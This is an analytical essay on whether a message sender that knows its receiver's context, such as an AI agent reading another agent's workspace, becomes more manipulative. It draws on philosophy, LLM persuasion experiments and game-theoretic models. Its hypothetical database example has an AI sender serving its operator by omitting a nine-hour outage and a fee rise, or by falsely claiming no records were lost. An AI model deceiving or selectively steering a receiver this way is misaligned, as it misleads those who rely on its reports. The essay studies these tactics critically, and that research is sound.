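# Does knowing the receiver's context make a sender more manipulative?

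## What a sender can know about its receiver, and what counts as manipulation

A writer usually knows something about the reader, and a language model may know a great deal, such as the question the reader asked, the notes the reader keeps, and an opinion the reader voiced an hour ago. This knowledge helps the writer answer the reader's actual question and leave out what the reader already has. It may also help the writer steer the reader towards a choice that suits the writer. Economists have studied such steering with games, and philosophers have studied it as manipulation. More recently, psychologists and machine learning researchers have run experiments in which language models write the messages.

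Suppose a company is deciding whether to move its customer records to a new database. One AI agent has read a 300-page report on trial migrations. A second agent must draft the recommendation but has no time to read the report, so the first agent sends it a message. Before writing, the first agent can look into the second agent's workspace. It finds the second agent's task, which is to recommend for or against the move by Friday. It also finds notes on the new system's price and speed, copied from a brochure, and a doubt about whether records could go missing in the move.

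The *sender* is the agent that writes a message, and the *receiver* is the agent that reads it and then believes or does something. Experiments on persuasion often call them the persuader and the target. The receiver's *context* is everything it has in view when it reads: instructions, documents, memory and earlier conversation. *Receiver conditioning* means making the content of a message depend on information about the receiver. Engineers want this for efficiency. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a system in which agents pass on only what the receiving agent's task requires. When the receiver is a person and the information is a profile of that person (age, personality, stated views), receiver conditioning is usually called *personalisation*.

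### What there is to know, and how a sender comes to know it

The least troubling thing to know about a receiver is its information need, the question it wants answered. In the database case, that is whether records go missing. Knowing the receiver's factual beliefs is also useful but easier to misuse. A sender that sees the brochure figures in the notes can leave them out to save space, but it can also see which facts the receiver lacks and wouldn't notice were missing. A sender may also know the receiver's goals, meaning the outcomes it wants and how it ranks them, perhaps with safety well above price.

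A sender may also know the receiver's *threshold*, which is how likely the receiver must think success is before it takes the action the sender wants. Suppose a company gains G if a migration goes well and loses L if it goes badly, both compared with not migrating. A receiver that puts the chance of success at p does best to migrate once pG ≥ (1 − p)L, so its threshold is L/(G + L). If the possible loss is nine times the possible gain, the threshold is 0.9, and a sender that knows this knows it has to get the receiver's estimate to at least 0.9.

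Weaknesses are tendencies to believe or act on poor grounds, such as accepting any figure with an auditor's name attached or hurrying as Friday approaches. A considerate sender could use knowledge of a weakness honestly, for example by pointing out that a certain figure is unaudited. Still, this is the kind of knowledge most people would least want to give a sender.

How the sender gets its information also matters. It may be given the information, as in the database case, ask for it, or infer it from what the receiver writes. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, built a persuasion game in which the persuader either sees what the target knows and values or has to find out by talking. An earlier paper on the same game, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind* (2025), describes what the persuader must do when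 it has to find out. It must realise that the target may have different information and values, work out which of these it needs to know, devise questions that will reveal them, judge when it has learned enough, and only then choose what to disclose.

Training is another source of information about the receiver. It gives a model information about what database buyers tend to worry about, and perhaps about how other language models tend to react to a given phrasing. Hiding the workspace from the sender therefore removes only one of its sources. Training can also affect how the sender behaves. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that systems trained to imitate internet text, or to win approval, clicks or watch time, can pick up manipulative behaviour that no designer intended.

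To use what it knows about a receiver, a sender needs *theory of mind*, the ability to represent what another agent knows, believes and wants. To persuade this way, it also needs what Moore and colleagues call *planning theory of mind*, the use of such a representation to choose actions that change the other agent's mental state. A model can recognise a mental state but fail to reason from it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, identified characters' mental states in 99.4% of cases but predicted their behaviour in only 28.9%. Reminding it of the mental state raised the second figure to 63.2%. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, asked pairs of models to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating, and varied whether each knew the other's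 profession. Most of the 14 models did badly when only one side knew, often because they confused their own knowledge with their partner's. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time in that condition, but it too struggled when neither side knew, unless the prompt told it to reflect on its partner's knowledge. Strong models can also plan actions that give others particular beliefs. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models move objects and direct characters between rooms so that the characters would end up with specified beliefs. GPT-5, a model from 2025, managed about 80% of the tasks and beat the human participants. Every model, like the humans, was better at producing true beliefs than false ones.

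### Three messages

*Persuasion*, in the broad sense, is changing a receiver's belief or choice through communication, whether fair or unfair. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, prefer a narrower sense: giving reasons that the other person can reflect on and evaluate. They worry that the broad sense makes it puzzling how persuasion turns from good to bad. Researchers who test language models mostly keep the broad sense and call the narrow one *rational persuasion*. *Deception* is causing someone to hold a false belief, on most accounts deliberately. As a first description, *manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting the receiver's reasoning, usually covertly, though philosophers disagree about nearly every part of that definition.

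In the database example, suppose the report on the trials contains the following facts. Of 40 trial migrations, 38 kept every record. The other two lost some records, which were restored from backups, in one case after nine hours offline. The licence fee rises by a third in the second year. Suppose also that the sender's operator wants the migration to go ahead.

The sender could write a message that opens with data loss, because the receiver is worried about it, and reports the 38 successes, the two failures and the nine-hour outage. It could add the fee increase, which is missing from the receiver's notes, and skip the speed figures, which the receiver already has. The sender would be using what it knows about the receiver in every line, and always for the receiver's benefit.

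Or the sender could write that 38 of 40 trials kept every record and that backups restored the rest. Every word is true, but the message omits the outage and the fee, and the sender can tell from the notes that the receiver won't notice either omission. This is *selective disclosure*, which means telling only true things while choosing which ones to tell. Anyone who summarizes 300 pages in a paragraph also has to select. The difference is whose purposes guide the selection, which nobody can tell from the message alone.

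The sender could instead write that no trial lost a record, which would be deception. Seeing into the workspace helps here too, because the sender can check that the receiver has nothing that would contradict the claim.

Susser and colleagues count nearly all deception as manipulation, so a false message is easy to classify. Whether a selective message is manipulative is harder to decide and depends on which account of manipulation is used.

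### Rival accounts of manipulation

Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), sorts most theories into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Some philosophers combine these approaches, and a few deny that any definition will work.

Taken literally, "bypassing reason" fits subliminal advertising or hypnosis, at least as films portray them, and very little else. The selective message wouldn't count as manipulation, since the receiver still reasons about it. If the phrase covers any non-rational influence, it includes far too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview. More recent versions hold that manipulation damages reasoning rather than bypassing it. Massimo Renzo holds that the manipulator exploits a person's capacity to respond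 to reasons so that the person responds badly to them. That describes the selective message fairly well, because the message works only on a receiver that responds to evidence.

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. They compare two sets of friends of a martini lover who ought not to drink. One set parades the finest martinis in front of the drinker, who gives in. The other quietly posts articles about alcohol and weight gain where the drinker will see them, and the drinker stays sober. On this view, only the friends who posted the articles have manipulated anyone, even though the drinker would agree that their influence led to a better decision. A message can therefore be true and beneficial and still be manipulative. Whether the selective message is manipulative depends on whether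 the receiver knows the sender's aim. If the receiver assumes it is reading a neutral summary, the influence is hidden. If the sender had opened by saying that its operator wants the migration approved, the receiver could have recognized the same facts as advocacy and discounted them.

The obvious objection is that people call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative even though they are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues accept that their definition excludes these cases. They reply that someone who sees the pressure and truly cannot resist it has been coerced, while someone who could have resisted has merely acted on bad reasons. This seems to exclude too much for the sake of a tidy definition. The definition is also hard to apply when the receiver is a language model, because "conscious awareness" then has no agreed meaning. A workable substitute is to ask whether anything in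 the receiver's context reveals the sender's aim.

A third view focuses on the receiver's vulnerability. Joel Rudinow, in one of the earliest analyses, defined manipulation as influence by deception "or by playing upon a supposed weakness" of the target. This definition covers open pressure, which the concealment view leaves out. It also requires knowledge of the receiver, or at least a guess about it, since nobody can play on a weakness without supposing that it exists. Such knowledge is less central for Susser and colleagues. They count hidden influence on a whole crowd as manipulation and treat close targeting as an aggravating condition, because the better a strategy fits one person's vulnerabilities, the more effective "one can expect" it to be. They don't measure this effect, but researchers have since begun to test it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues,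 2026) is one such study, and its taxonomy adopts hiddenness, exploitation and targeting from Susser and colleagues.

The selective message is perhaps easiest to judge under Noggle's own account, which treats manipulation as a form of trickery. Noggle defines manipulation as inducing a mistake, such as a false belief, attention to the wrong things or an emotion that does not suit the situation. A receiver that fails to consider the nine-hour outage has made such a mistake, no matter who caused it or how openly. To cover pressure, Noggle adds that people who yield to it also make a mistake, because they act against their own better judgement. Critics doubt that pressure always works this way.

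All these accounts have difficulty with intent when the sender is a machine. Susser and colleagues require that someone intends the influence to be hidden. Michael Klenk requires only that the influencer disregards whether the method reveals genuine reasons to the target, a condition that a system trained purely on results could easily meet. Carroll and colleagues define intent without making claims about machine minds. On their definition, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One sign of intent would be that the system adapts to changed circumstances in ways that preserve or increase its influence. An experimenter can look for this by changing what the sender sees and checking whether and how its message changes.

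### With the information and without it

An experimenter can measure the effect of knowing about the receiver by having the same sender write to the same receiver with and without that information, keeping the goal and evidence fixed, and comparing the results. Human receivers can't forget the first message before reading a second, so the experimenter randomly assigns them to one of the two conditions instead. Moore and colleagues' game uses this design.

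Many striking results do not separate the effect of information about the receiver from the effect of the persuader. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI with a profile of each participant persuades 60% of them, and that human persuaders without profiles manage 45%. The 15-point gap could come from the persuader or the profiles. If the same AI persuades 58% without profiles, then the profiles added 2 points, and the rest came from other differences, such as more facts, more fluent prose or more patience. Moore and colleagues make the same complaint about open-ended persuasion tests. A model can win with memorised arguments, standard rhetoric or facts that are new to the target, so unless the experimenter controls what the persuader knows about the target, a win is weak evidence that the persuader used a model of the target's mind.

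When senders with and without the receiver's context are compared, those without it still have what they learned in training, and in a conversation they can ask questions. A small difference may therefore mean that the context is useless for steering the receiver, or that the sender soon found it out for itself. If the sender wants what the receiver wants, a higher success rate is good news, so the comparison is most informative about manipulation when the sender's and receiver's interests diverge.

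Success rate, the share of receivers that end up believing or doing what the sender wanted, is the easiest result to count, but it doesn't measure whether the receivers are better off as a result. *Receiver surplus* is the value of the decision a receiver makes after reading the message, minus the value of the decision it would have made otherwise, both judged by the receiver's own goals. Carroll and colleagues similarly discuss harm as a comparison with what would have happened without the action, and they warn that the choice of baseline is delicate because people change anyway. The database case shows why the baseline matters. Without any message, the receiver would have decided from a brochure. The selective message may well lead to a better decision than the brochure, but a worse one than a message from a sender that had never seen the receiver's notes. Surplus would then be positive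 in both conditions, but lower when the sender had seen the notes.

Experimenters need to measure the means a sender uses separately from the outcome, by counting false statements, omissions that matter to the receiver, concealed aims and attempts to play on a weakness. This also means they don't have to settle the philosophers' dispute first. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm, which lies in the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. Across its experiments with 10,101 participants, how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often it succeeded, so neither measure can replace the other. In the database case, if the honest message and the selective one both get the migration approved,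 an experimenter who counts only approvals will record no difference between them.

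## Game theory: what a sender gains from knowing a rational receiver

Game theorists have worked out what a sender gains from knowing about a receiver in an idealised case. The receiver knows what the sender wants, knows that the sender chose its message accordingly, and revises its beliefs correctly by Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. This case is a useful baseline because none of the sender's gain comes from errors in the receiver's reasoning. The size of the gain depends heavily on whether the receiver has grounds to believe the message at all.

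### Cheap talk

In *cheap talk*, messages don't directly affect either side's payoff, don't commit the sender to anything and can't be verified. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). The sender observes a number, such as the quality of a product on a scale from 0 to 1, and the receiver picks an action to suit it. The sender wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would exaggerate, so the receiver can't rely on them. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the number lies in.

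Suppose every number is equally likely, the sender wants an action 0.1 above the receiver's ideal, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. The most the sender can credibly convey is whether the number is above or below 0.3. The receiver responds to "below" with 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, and a sender that has observed exactly 0.3, and so wants 0.4, is indifferent between the two. If the gap in preferences shrinks to 0.05, three intervals become possible. At 0.25 or more the sender can convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel established the general pattern, that communication is more informative when the two sides want more similar things. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired the proof that such equilibria exist; the theorem itself was right.)

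Suppose the receiver can only choose yes or no, and the sender wants a yes whatever the facts. If some message produced a yes, the sender would always send it. The message would then carry no information, so a receiver that started out unconvinced would stay unconvinced. The sender therefore gains nothing from knowing the receiver's exact threshold for saying yes.

### Bayesian persuasion

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, assume that the receiver has grounds to believe the sender. The sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, the receiver knows the rule, and the sender can't distort or conceal the result afterwards. In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and so convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5.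 The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor can't fake evidence and must report the full outcome of the investigation, but can design the investigation, for example by deciding which forensic tests to order.

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, explains the solution with ten defendants, three of them guilty. A perfectly revealing investigation puts the three guilty defendants in a bin marked "convict" and the seven innocent ones in a bin marked "acquit", so the judge convicts 30% of them. If the prosecutor moves one innocent defendant into the convict bin, the judge, who knows how the sorting works, sees that three-quarters of the bin is guilty and still convicts everyone in it. The prosecutor can move two more. Half the bin is then guilty and the judge is indifferent, but Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent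 receiver does what the sender prefers. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. For a single defendant, this means an investigation that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty and does so three times in seven if innocent.

The general method works with beliefs instead of tests. The receiver's belief is called its *prior* before the message and its *posterior* afterwards. Averaged over the messages it might get, the posterior must equal the prior, because a receiver that expected its belief to rise on average ought to have raised it already. In the example, the judge's belief ends at 0 with probability 0.4 and at 0.5 with probability 0.6, which averages to 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only restriction, meaning that every spread of posteriors that averages to the prior results from some disclosure rule. The sender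 can therefore choose the best spread directly, without considering tests.

The sender's highest achievable payoff can be found from a graph of its expected payoff against the receiver's belief. For the prosecutor, the graph is a step, at 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and at 1 from there on. If the sender splits the prior into two posteriors, its expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the graph's points at those posteriors. The highest payoff that any split can reach is the height at the prior of the *concave envelope*, the smallest concave function that nowhere falls below the graph. Here the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5, then stays flat, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. More generally, for a receiver with prior p and a threshold t above p, the sender's best success rate is p/t.

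The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Acquitting everyone would have been right 70% of the time, and so is following the investigation, since all the acquittals and half of the convictions are correct. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same thing in a market. A firm that knows what a customer could get elsewhere can design a product trial so that the people who buy are only just willing to, which leaves them no surplus. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) describes a receiver payoff of zero as common in these models when the receiver chooses among separate actions.

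Commitment is a strong assumption, but Kamenica and Gentzkow describe real situations that come close to it. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register trials before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider the results. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no sender, in any communication game with the same preferences and prior, can gain more than a sender who can commit, so p/t is an upper bound even when commitment fails.

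A sender can sometimes do as well without full commitment. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, split commitment into three parts: the receiver knows what the sender investigated, the sender discloses everything it found, and the sender can't fabricate results. They keep only the ban on fabrication, so their sender privately runs as many tests as circumstances allow and shows whichever results it likes. It can still match a committed sender, provided that it can always run at least one test and that the receiver has some reasonable response bad enough to deter it from deviating. In their example, a buyer's belief in a product starts at 0.5 and must reach 0.75 for the buyer to adopt it, so a committed sender succeeds two-thirds of the time. If the sender can instead run two tests on average and shows only the best result, a favourable result must be strong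 enough to raise the belief of someone who takes it at face value to 0.83. The buyer allows for the tests it hasn't seen, lowers that figure to 0.75, and adopts as often as it would with a committed sender. Selective disclosure of checkable facts can therefore be enough for this kind of persuasion, even when the receiver knows it is happening.

### Seeing the threshold

Both models so far assume that the sender knows the receiver's threshold. We can find out how much the sender gains from that knowledge by considering a sender who lacks it.

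Suppose receivers face a proposal that is good with probability 0.3. A receiver with threshold t gains 1 − t by acting on a good proposal and loses t by acting on a bad one, so a receiver who believes the proposal is good with probability b gains b − t on average by acting. Half the receivers are lenient, with t = 0.4, and half are strict, with t = 0.75. The sender is committed and wants every receiver to act.

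A sender that sees the threshold raises each receiver's belief exactly to it. It succeeds with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 against a lenient receiver and 0.3/0.75 = 0.4 against a strict one, or 0.575 on average. A sender that doesn't see the threshold must use the same rule for everyone. If it aims for a belief of 0.4, it succeeds in producing that belief 75% of the time, but only the lenient half then act, for a success rate of 0.375. If it aims for 0.75, it produces that belief only 40% of the time, but both types then act, for a success rate of 0.4. Mixing the two aims does no better, because the point for a belief of 0.4 lies below the concave envelope, so the sender aims for 0.75.

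Lenient receivers benefit when the sender can't see their threshold. They would act at a belief of 0.4, but the evidence they get raises their belief to 0.75. They therefore gain 0.35 each time they act, which happens with probability 0.4, so their surplus is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. Complete information would give them slightly more, 0.18. If the sender can see the threshold, lenient receivers' surplus drops to zero. Strict receivers get zero in both cases.

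When 80% of receivers are lenient, the sender that can't see thresholds switches its aim to the lenient threshold of 0.4. This gives a success rate of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, compared with 0.4 from aiming at the strict threshold. Strict receivers then never act, and lenient ones act only when they are exactly at break-even. Seeing each receiver's threshold raises the success rate to 0.68. The extra 0.08 comes entirely from strict receivers, who now act 40% of the time, also at break-even.

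| Share of lenient receivers | Does the sender see the threshold? | Success rate | Surplus, lenient | Surplus, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 50% | Yes | 0.575 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | No | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | Yes | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing the receiver's type can't hurt the sender, which is free to ignore it, and strictly helps when there are receivers of both types. Whether it harms the receivers depends on what the sender would have done without it. With these thresholds, an uninformed sender writes for the strict receivers if fewer than 8 in 15 receivers are lenient. The lenient ones then get better evidence than it takes to persuade them, and they lose that benefit when the sender learns their type. Above that share, the uninformed sender writes for the lenient receivers, so they have no such benefit to lose. Because the success rate rises in both halves of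 the table but receivers lose in only one, a higher success rate is poor evidence of harm, at least with rational receivers.

A lenient receiver would like to seem strict to the sender, or to become strict. If it could bind itself to act only at some higher belief T, its surplus against a sender that knows T would be 0.3 − 0.12/T, which rises to 0.18 when T reaches 1. In *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, the receiver would also willingly commit to a higher threshold. Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021), in *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*, prove a related result for a sender that partly shares the receiver's interests. With two possible states of the world, a receiver that is less able to take the sender's preferred action does at least as well as a freer one, because the sender has to tell it more. This can fail with three or more states.

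The result also depends on how much the sender cares about the receiver. Suppose the sender gets 1 whenever the receiver acts, plus some weight times the receiver's gain or loss. When a lenient receiver acts on a bad proposal, the sender gets 1 minus 0.4 times the weight. This is negative if the weight exceeds 2.5, so a sender that sees the threshold then does best to reveal everything. The lenient receiver keeps its full 0.18 in that case.

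### Asking the receiver

The sender in Section 1 could look into the receiver's workspace, but a sender can also ask the receiver directly. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) study a sender that asks the receiver for its private type and decides what to disclose based on the answer. The type is the receiver's threshold for acting, described above, and gives no information about whether the proposal is good. They prove that when the receiver has two actions and payoffs are linear in the state, anything the sender can achieve by asking, it can also achieve by using a single disclosure rule for all receivers.

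In the example, suppose the sender promises enough evidence to raise the receiver's belief to 0.4 if it admits to being lenient, and to 0.75 if it claims to be strict. A lenient receiver gains nothing by telling the truth and 0.14 by lying, so it lies, and the sender's success rate falls back to 0.4. Looking at the receiver's context raised that rate by 0.175, but asking the receiver doesn't raise it at all. This matters for the design of AI systems because an agent that can read another agent's notes doesn't need that agent's cooperation.

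Kolotilin and colleagues identify two limits to this result. It fails if the receiver's payoff isn't linear in the state. They also show in a supplement that with more than two actions, asking the receiver can generally achieve outcomes that no common rule can. For example, an agent that may migrate all, some or none of its records might reveal something useful by its answer.

They also work out the best common rule when receivers' thresholds span a range and the proposal has many possible qualities. For a large class of distributions, including the uniform and the bell curve, the sender reveals the exact quality when it is below a cutoff and otherwise reveals only that it is above the cutoff. If every receiver becomes more reluctant, the cutoff rises and the sender reveals more. The strict receivers in the example protected the lenient ones in the same way. They apply the result to a government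 deciding which news outlets to close. Under their assumptions, the government does best to keep only the sufficiently loyal outlets open, and it gains nothing further by restricting each reader to one outlet of the reader's choice.

### Receivers with evidence of their own

A receiver's context may also contain evidence about the world, such as the brochure in the database case. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, model a receiver that consults a source the sender can't see, like a shopper who reads a review site before deciding. The receiver combines the sender's signal s and the private signal r by Bayes's rule, so its final belief in each state is proportional to the product of the state's prior probability and the probabilities of the two signals in that state. The sender's plan must satisfy an incentive constraint for every pair of signals.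 If the plan has the receiver act after seeing s and r, acting must be the receiver's best choice given both.

The sender therefore faces several thresholds instead of one. Suppose a receiver acts at 0.5, has a prior of 0.3 as before, and has read a review that is right two times in three. A favourable review doubles the odds that the proposal is good, and an unfavourable one halves them. After a favourable review, the sender's message only needs to be strong enough to bring someone who hadn't read the review to a belief of 1/3. After an unfavourable one, it needs to be strong enough to bring that person to 2/3. A sender that can't see the review does best to aim for 2/3, and succeeds 45% of the time. A sender that can see it tailors its evidence to each case and succeeds 60% of the time, the same as if the receiver had read nothing. Letting the sender see the review reduces the receiver's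 surplus from 0.075 to zero.

So the receiver's own evidence protects it here, but only while the sender can't see that evidence. The sender's problem quickly gets harder with more states and more private signals. Each private signal cuts the space of possible beliefs in two, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of states. Vurankaya and Topcu mainly study whether a sender can learn the hidden source from the receiver's actions, which is a separate question from how much the sender gains from knowing it.

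### A sender that knows almost nothing

The sender that couldn't see thresholds in the example still knew the proportions of lenient and strict receivers. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) studies a sender without even that knowledge. This sender is committed and knows the prior, but doesn't know how the receiver values the outcomes, only that it will say yes or no. The paper measures *regret*, the difference in success rate between a sender that knows the receiver's payoffs and one that doesn't, for whichever receiver makes that difference largest.

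With two states of the world, the sender can hold its regret to 1/2. With n states, its regret is at least 1 − 2/√n, which approaches 1 as n grows, so with many states it can guarantee almost nothing. The proof uses a receiver for whom one state is excellent, a fair number are disastrous and the rest are mildly bad. A sender that knew which state was excellent could pool it with the mildly bad ones and get a yes nearly every time. An ignorant sender can't do this because it can't tell the excellent state from the disastrous ones.

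But if the sender knows just the order in which the receiver ranks the states, for instance that higher quality is always better, it can keep its regret to at most 1/e, about 0.37, however many states there are. It does this by randomising how many poor cases it pools with the good ones, so that its message is sometimes strong enough to persuade a strict receiver and sometimes only a lenient one.

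In the threshold example, this rule succeeds with probability 0.38 against a lenient receiver and 0.03 against a strict one, in each case 0.37 less than a sender that knows the threshold. With equal numbers of each type, the average is about 0.21, compared with 0.4 for a sender that knows the proportions and 0.575 for one that sees each threshold. The 0.21 is low partly because the rule minimises the largest possible shortfall from a knowing sender's success rate. Revealing the truth would succeed 30% of the time with both types, but it would leave a larger shortfall against a receiver with a threshold barely above 0.3, whom a knowing sender would persuade almost every time. Babichenko and colleagues also show that even a sender that knows the order cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of a knowing sender's success rate.

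When there are many possible states, the most valuable thing for a sender to learn may be how the receiver ranks the outcomes, which is often also the easiest thing to guess. A sender can know that an agent would rather not lose customer records without reading the agent's notes. Hiding the workspace from the sender would therefore keep the agent's exact threshold private, but not its ranking.

### When the receiver's information helps the sender

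In Bayesian persuasion, evidence that the receiver gets from elsewhere can only hurt the sender, because a committed sender would already have supplied any evidence that helped. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) shows with a small example that this reasoning fails in cheap talk.

A policymaker chooses between policy A, policy B and doing nothing. A is right in one state of the world and B in the other, the two states are equally likely, and the policymaker is willing to adopt a policy once it is at least 60% sure that the policy is right. An expert who knows the state gets 3 from A, 4 from B and 1 from nothing, whatever the state. If the expert could commit in advance to a rule for what to recommend in each state, it could get about 3.8 on average. Without commitment, all the messages it uses must be worth the same to it, since otherwise it would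 always send the better one. The most it can get is then 3. It always recommends B when B is right. When A is right, it recommends B just often enough that a recommendation of B leaves the policymaker exactly 60% sure of B, and otherwise it recommends A. After a recommendation of B, the policymaker adopts B two-thirds of the time and otherwise does nothing, which is worth 3 to the expert, the same as A.

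If the policymaker has a weak private signal that is right 60% of the time, the expert's average payoff rises from 3 to about 3.17, by Arieli and colleagues' formula. When A is right, the expert still gets 3. When B is right, the signal usually supports the recommendation, so the policymaker adopts B more often and the expert gets 3.33. The expert benefits without ever seeing the signal, because the policymaker has a way to check the claim, which makes a true claim more persuasive.

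This result is fragile. Suppose there is another policy, the expert's least favorite and worth 0 to it, which the policymaker adopts when at least 80% sure that A's state holds. Revealing that state would now give the expert 0. To get 3, the expert has to randomize between its two messages in both states, so it must be indifferent between them in both. That is impossible if the policymaker has even a very weak private signal, and the payoff of 3 disappears, although an equilibrium worth 2 can survive. Arieli and colleagues also note that in models closer to Crawford and Sobel's, the receiver's private information typically makes communication coarser.

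### Where language models may not fit

These models make assumptions that may not hold when a language model writes or reads the message, and the most doubtful is that the sender can commit. A model that writes one message to a stranger has made no commitment the stranger can check. This matters less if the sender attaches logs of tests that the receiver can rerun, since Arieli and Stewart's result requires only evidence that the sender can't forge. They also cite work in which a sender limited to cheap talk gets close to the payoff it would get with commitment, because it has a reputation to protect. A model that answers millions of people in much the same way might acquire such a reputation, though each receiver sees only a few of the answers.

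The sender also has to know the receiver's prior. In the threshold example, the rule aimed at lenient receivers sends the favourable message whenever the proposal is good and about 64% of the time when it is bad. The message raises a receiver's belief that the proposal is good from 0.3 to 0.4, which is just enough for it to act. The rule leaves no margin for error, so a receiver that started at 0.25 ends at 0.34 and doesn't act, and the success rate falls from 75% to zero. A language model may not have a stable prior, since its estimate can shift with the wording of the question. Seeing the receiver's current notes could therefore help a sender more than the threshold example suggests, because the notes may show the receiver's prior.

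Finally, the receiver may not update correctly. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) consider a receiver that moves only a fraction α of the way from its prior to the belief that the evidence warrants, as people may do when they distrust advice from an algorithm. This stubbornness works like a higher threshold. To move the receiver from a prior p to a threshold t, the sender needs evidence that would take a perfect reasoner to p + (t − p)/α. If α is one half, a lenient receiver needs evidence that would take a perfect reasoner to 0.5. The sender's success rate then drops from 0.75 to 0.6, and the receiver gains 0.06 even though the sender knows everything about it. With the same α, no evidence is enough to persuade a strict receiver.

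Overreaction has the opposite effect. A lenient receiver that moved its belief twice as far as it should would act on evidence worth only 0.35. A sender that knew this would succeed 86% of the time, and the receiver would lose about 0.04 on average by reading the message. A perfectly rational receiver can't lose on average this way, because it can always ignore what it reads. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in real life, limited rationality is probably involved. A receiver can fall short of full rationality by overreacting to good evidence, or by taking a message at face value when the sender has chosen it to suit that receiver.

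## Game theory: receivers who do not allow for being targeted

A *wary* receiver allows for the possibility that the sender tailored the message to it, while an *unwary* one takes the message at face value. An unwary receiver may still reason correctly from everything it reads, but not know that the sender has seen its preferences.

### Two attributes, one of them shown

A made-up example illustrates the difference. A phone has two attributes, its battery and its camera, and each is independently good or bad with probability 1/2. The buyer cares about only one of them, which is worth 1 if good and 0 if bad. The phone costs 0.4. The seller can show the buyer only one attribute and can't misreport it.

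A seller that doesn't know which attribute the buyer cares about picks one at random. Half the time it picks the one that matters, and the buyer then buys only if that attribute is good. The other half of the time the buyer learns nothing useful but buys anyway, because the expected value of 0.5 is more than the price. The seller makes a sale 75% of the time. The buyer's surplus, measured here relative to not buying, is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2.

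A seller who knows which of two attributes a buyer cares about shows that attribute if it is good. If it is bad, the seller shows the other one instead. A wary buyer who sees the irrelevant attribute infers that the relevant one is bad and declines, but an unwary buyer infers nothing from the choice and buys.

| | Sales | Buyer's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Seller doesn't know the buyer's preference | 75% | 0.2 |
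| Seller knows, buyer is wary | 50% | 0.3 |
| Seller knows, buyer is unwary | 100% | 0.1 |

The wary buyer does as well as they would with complete information, while the unwary buyer does only as well as if they had bought without reading anything. The seller would like to know the buyer's preference without the buyer realising it.

The harm to the unwary buyer depends on the price. At 0.6, an irrelevant attribute no longer persuades anyone, so an informed seller sells to both kinds of buyer exactly when the phone suits them. Both then get 0.2, compared with 0.1 from a seller that picks at random. Being unwary harms buyers only when they would have bought without any good news.

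### Selective disclosure

Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) study a more general version in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*. Their buyer cares about both attributes, whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution, and buys if the expected total exceeds the value of the best alternative. The seller can show only one attribute because attention and advertising space are limited. An uninformed seller shows one at random, while an informed seller shows the one this buyer values more. For example, ski resorts on Facebook advertise family activities to parents and parties to younger users.

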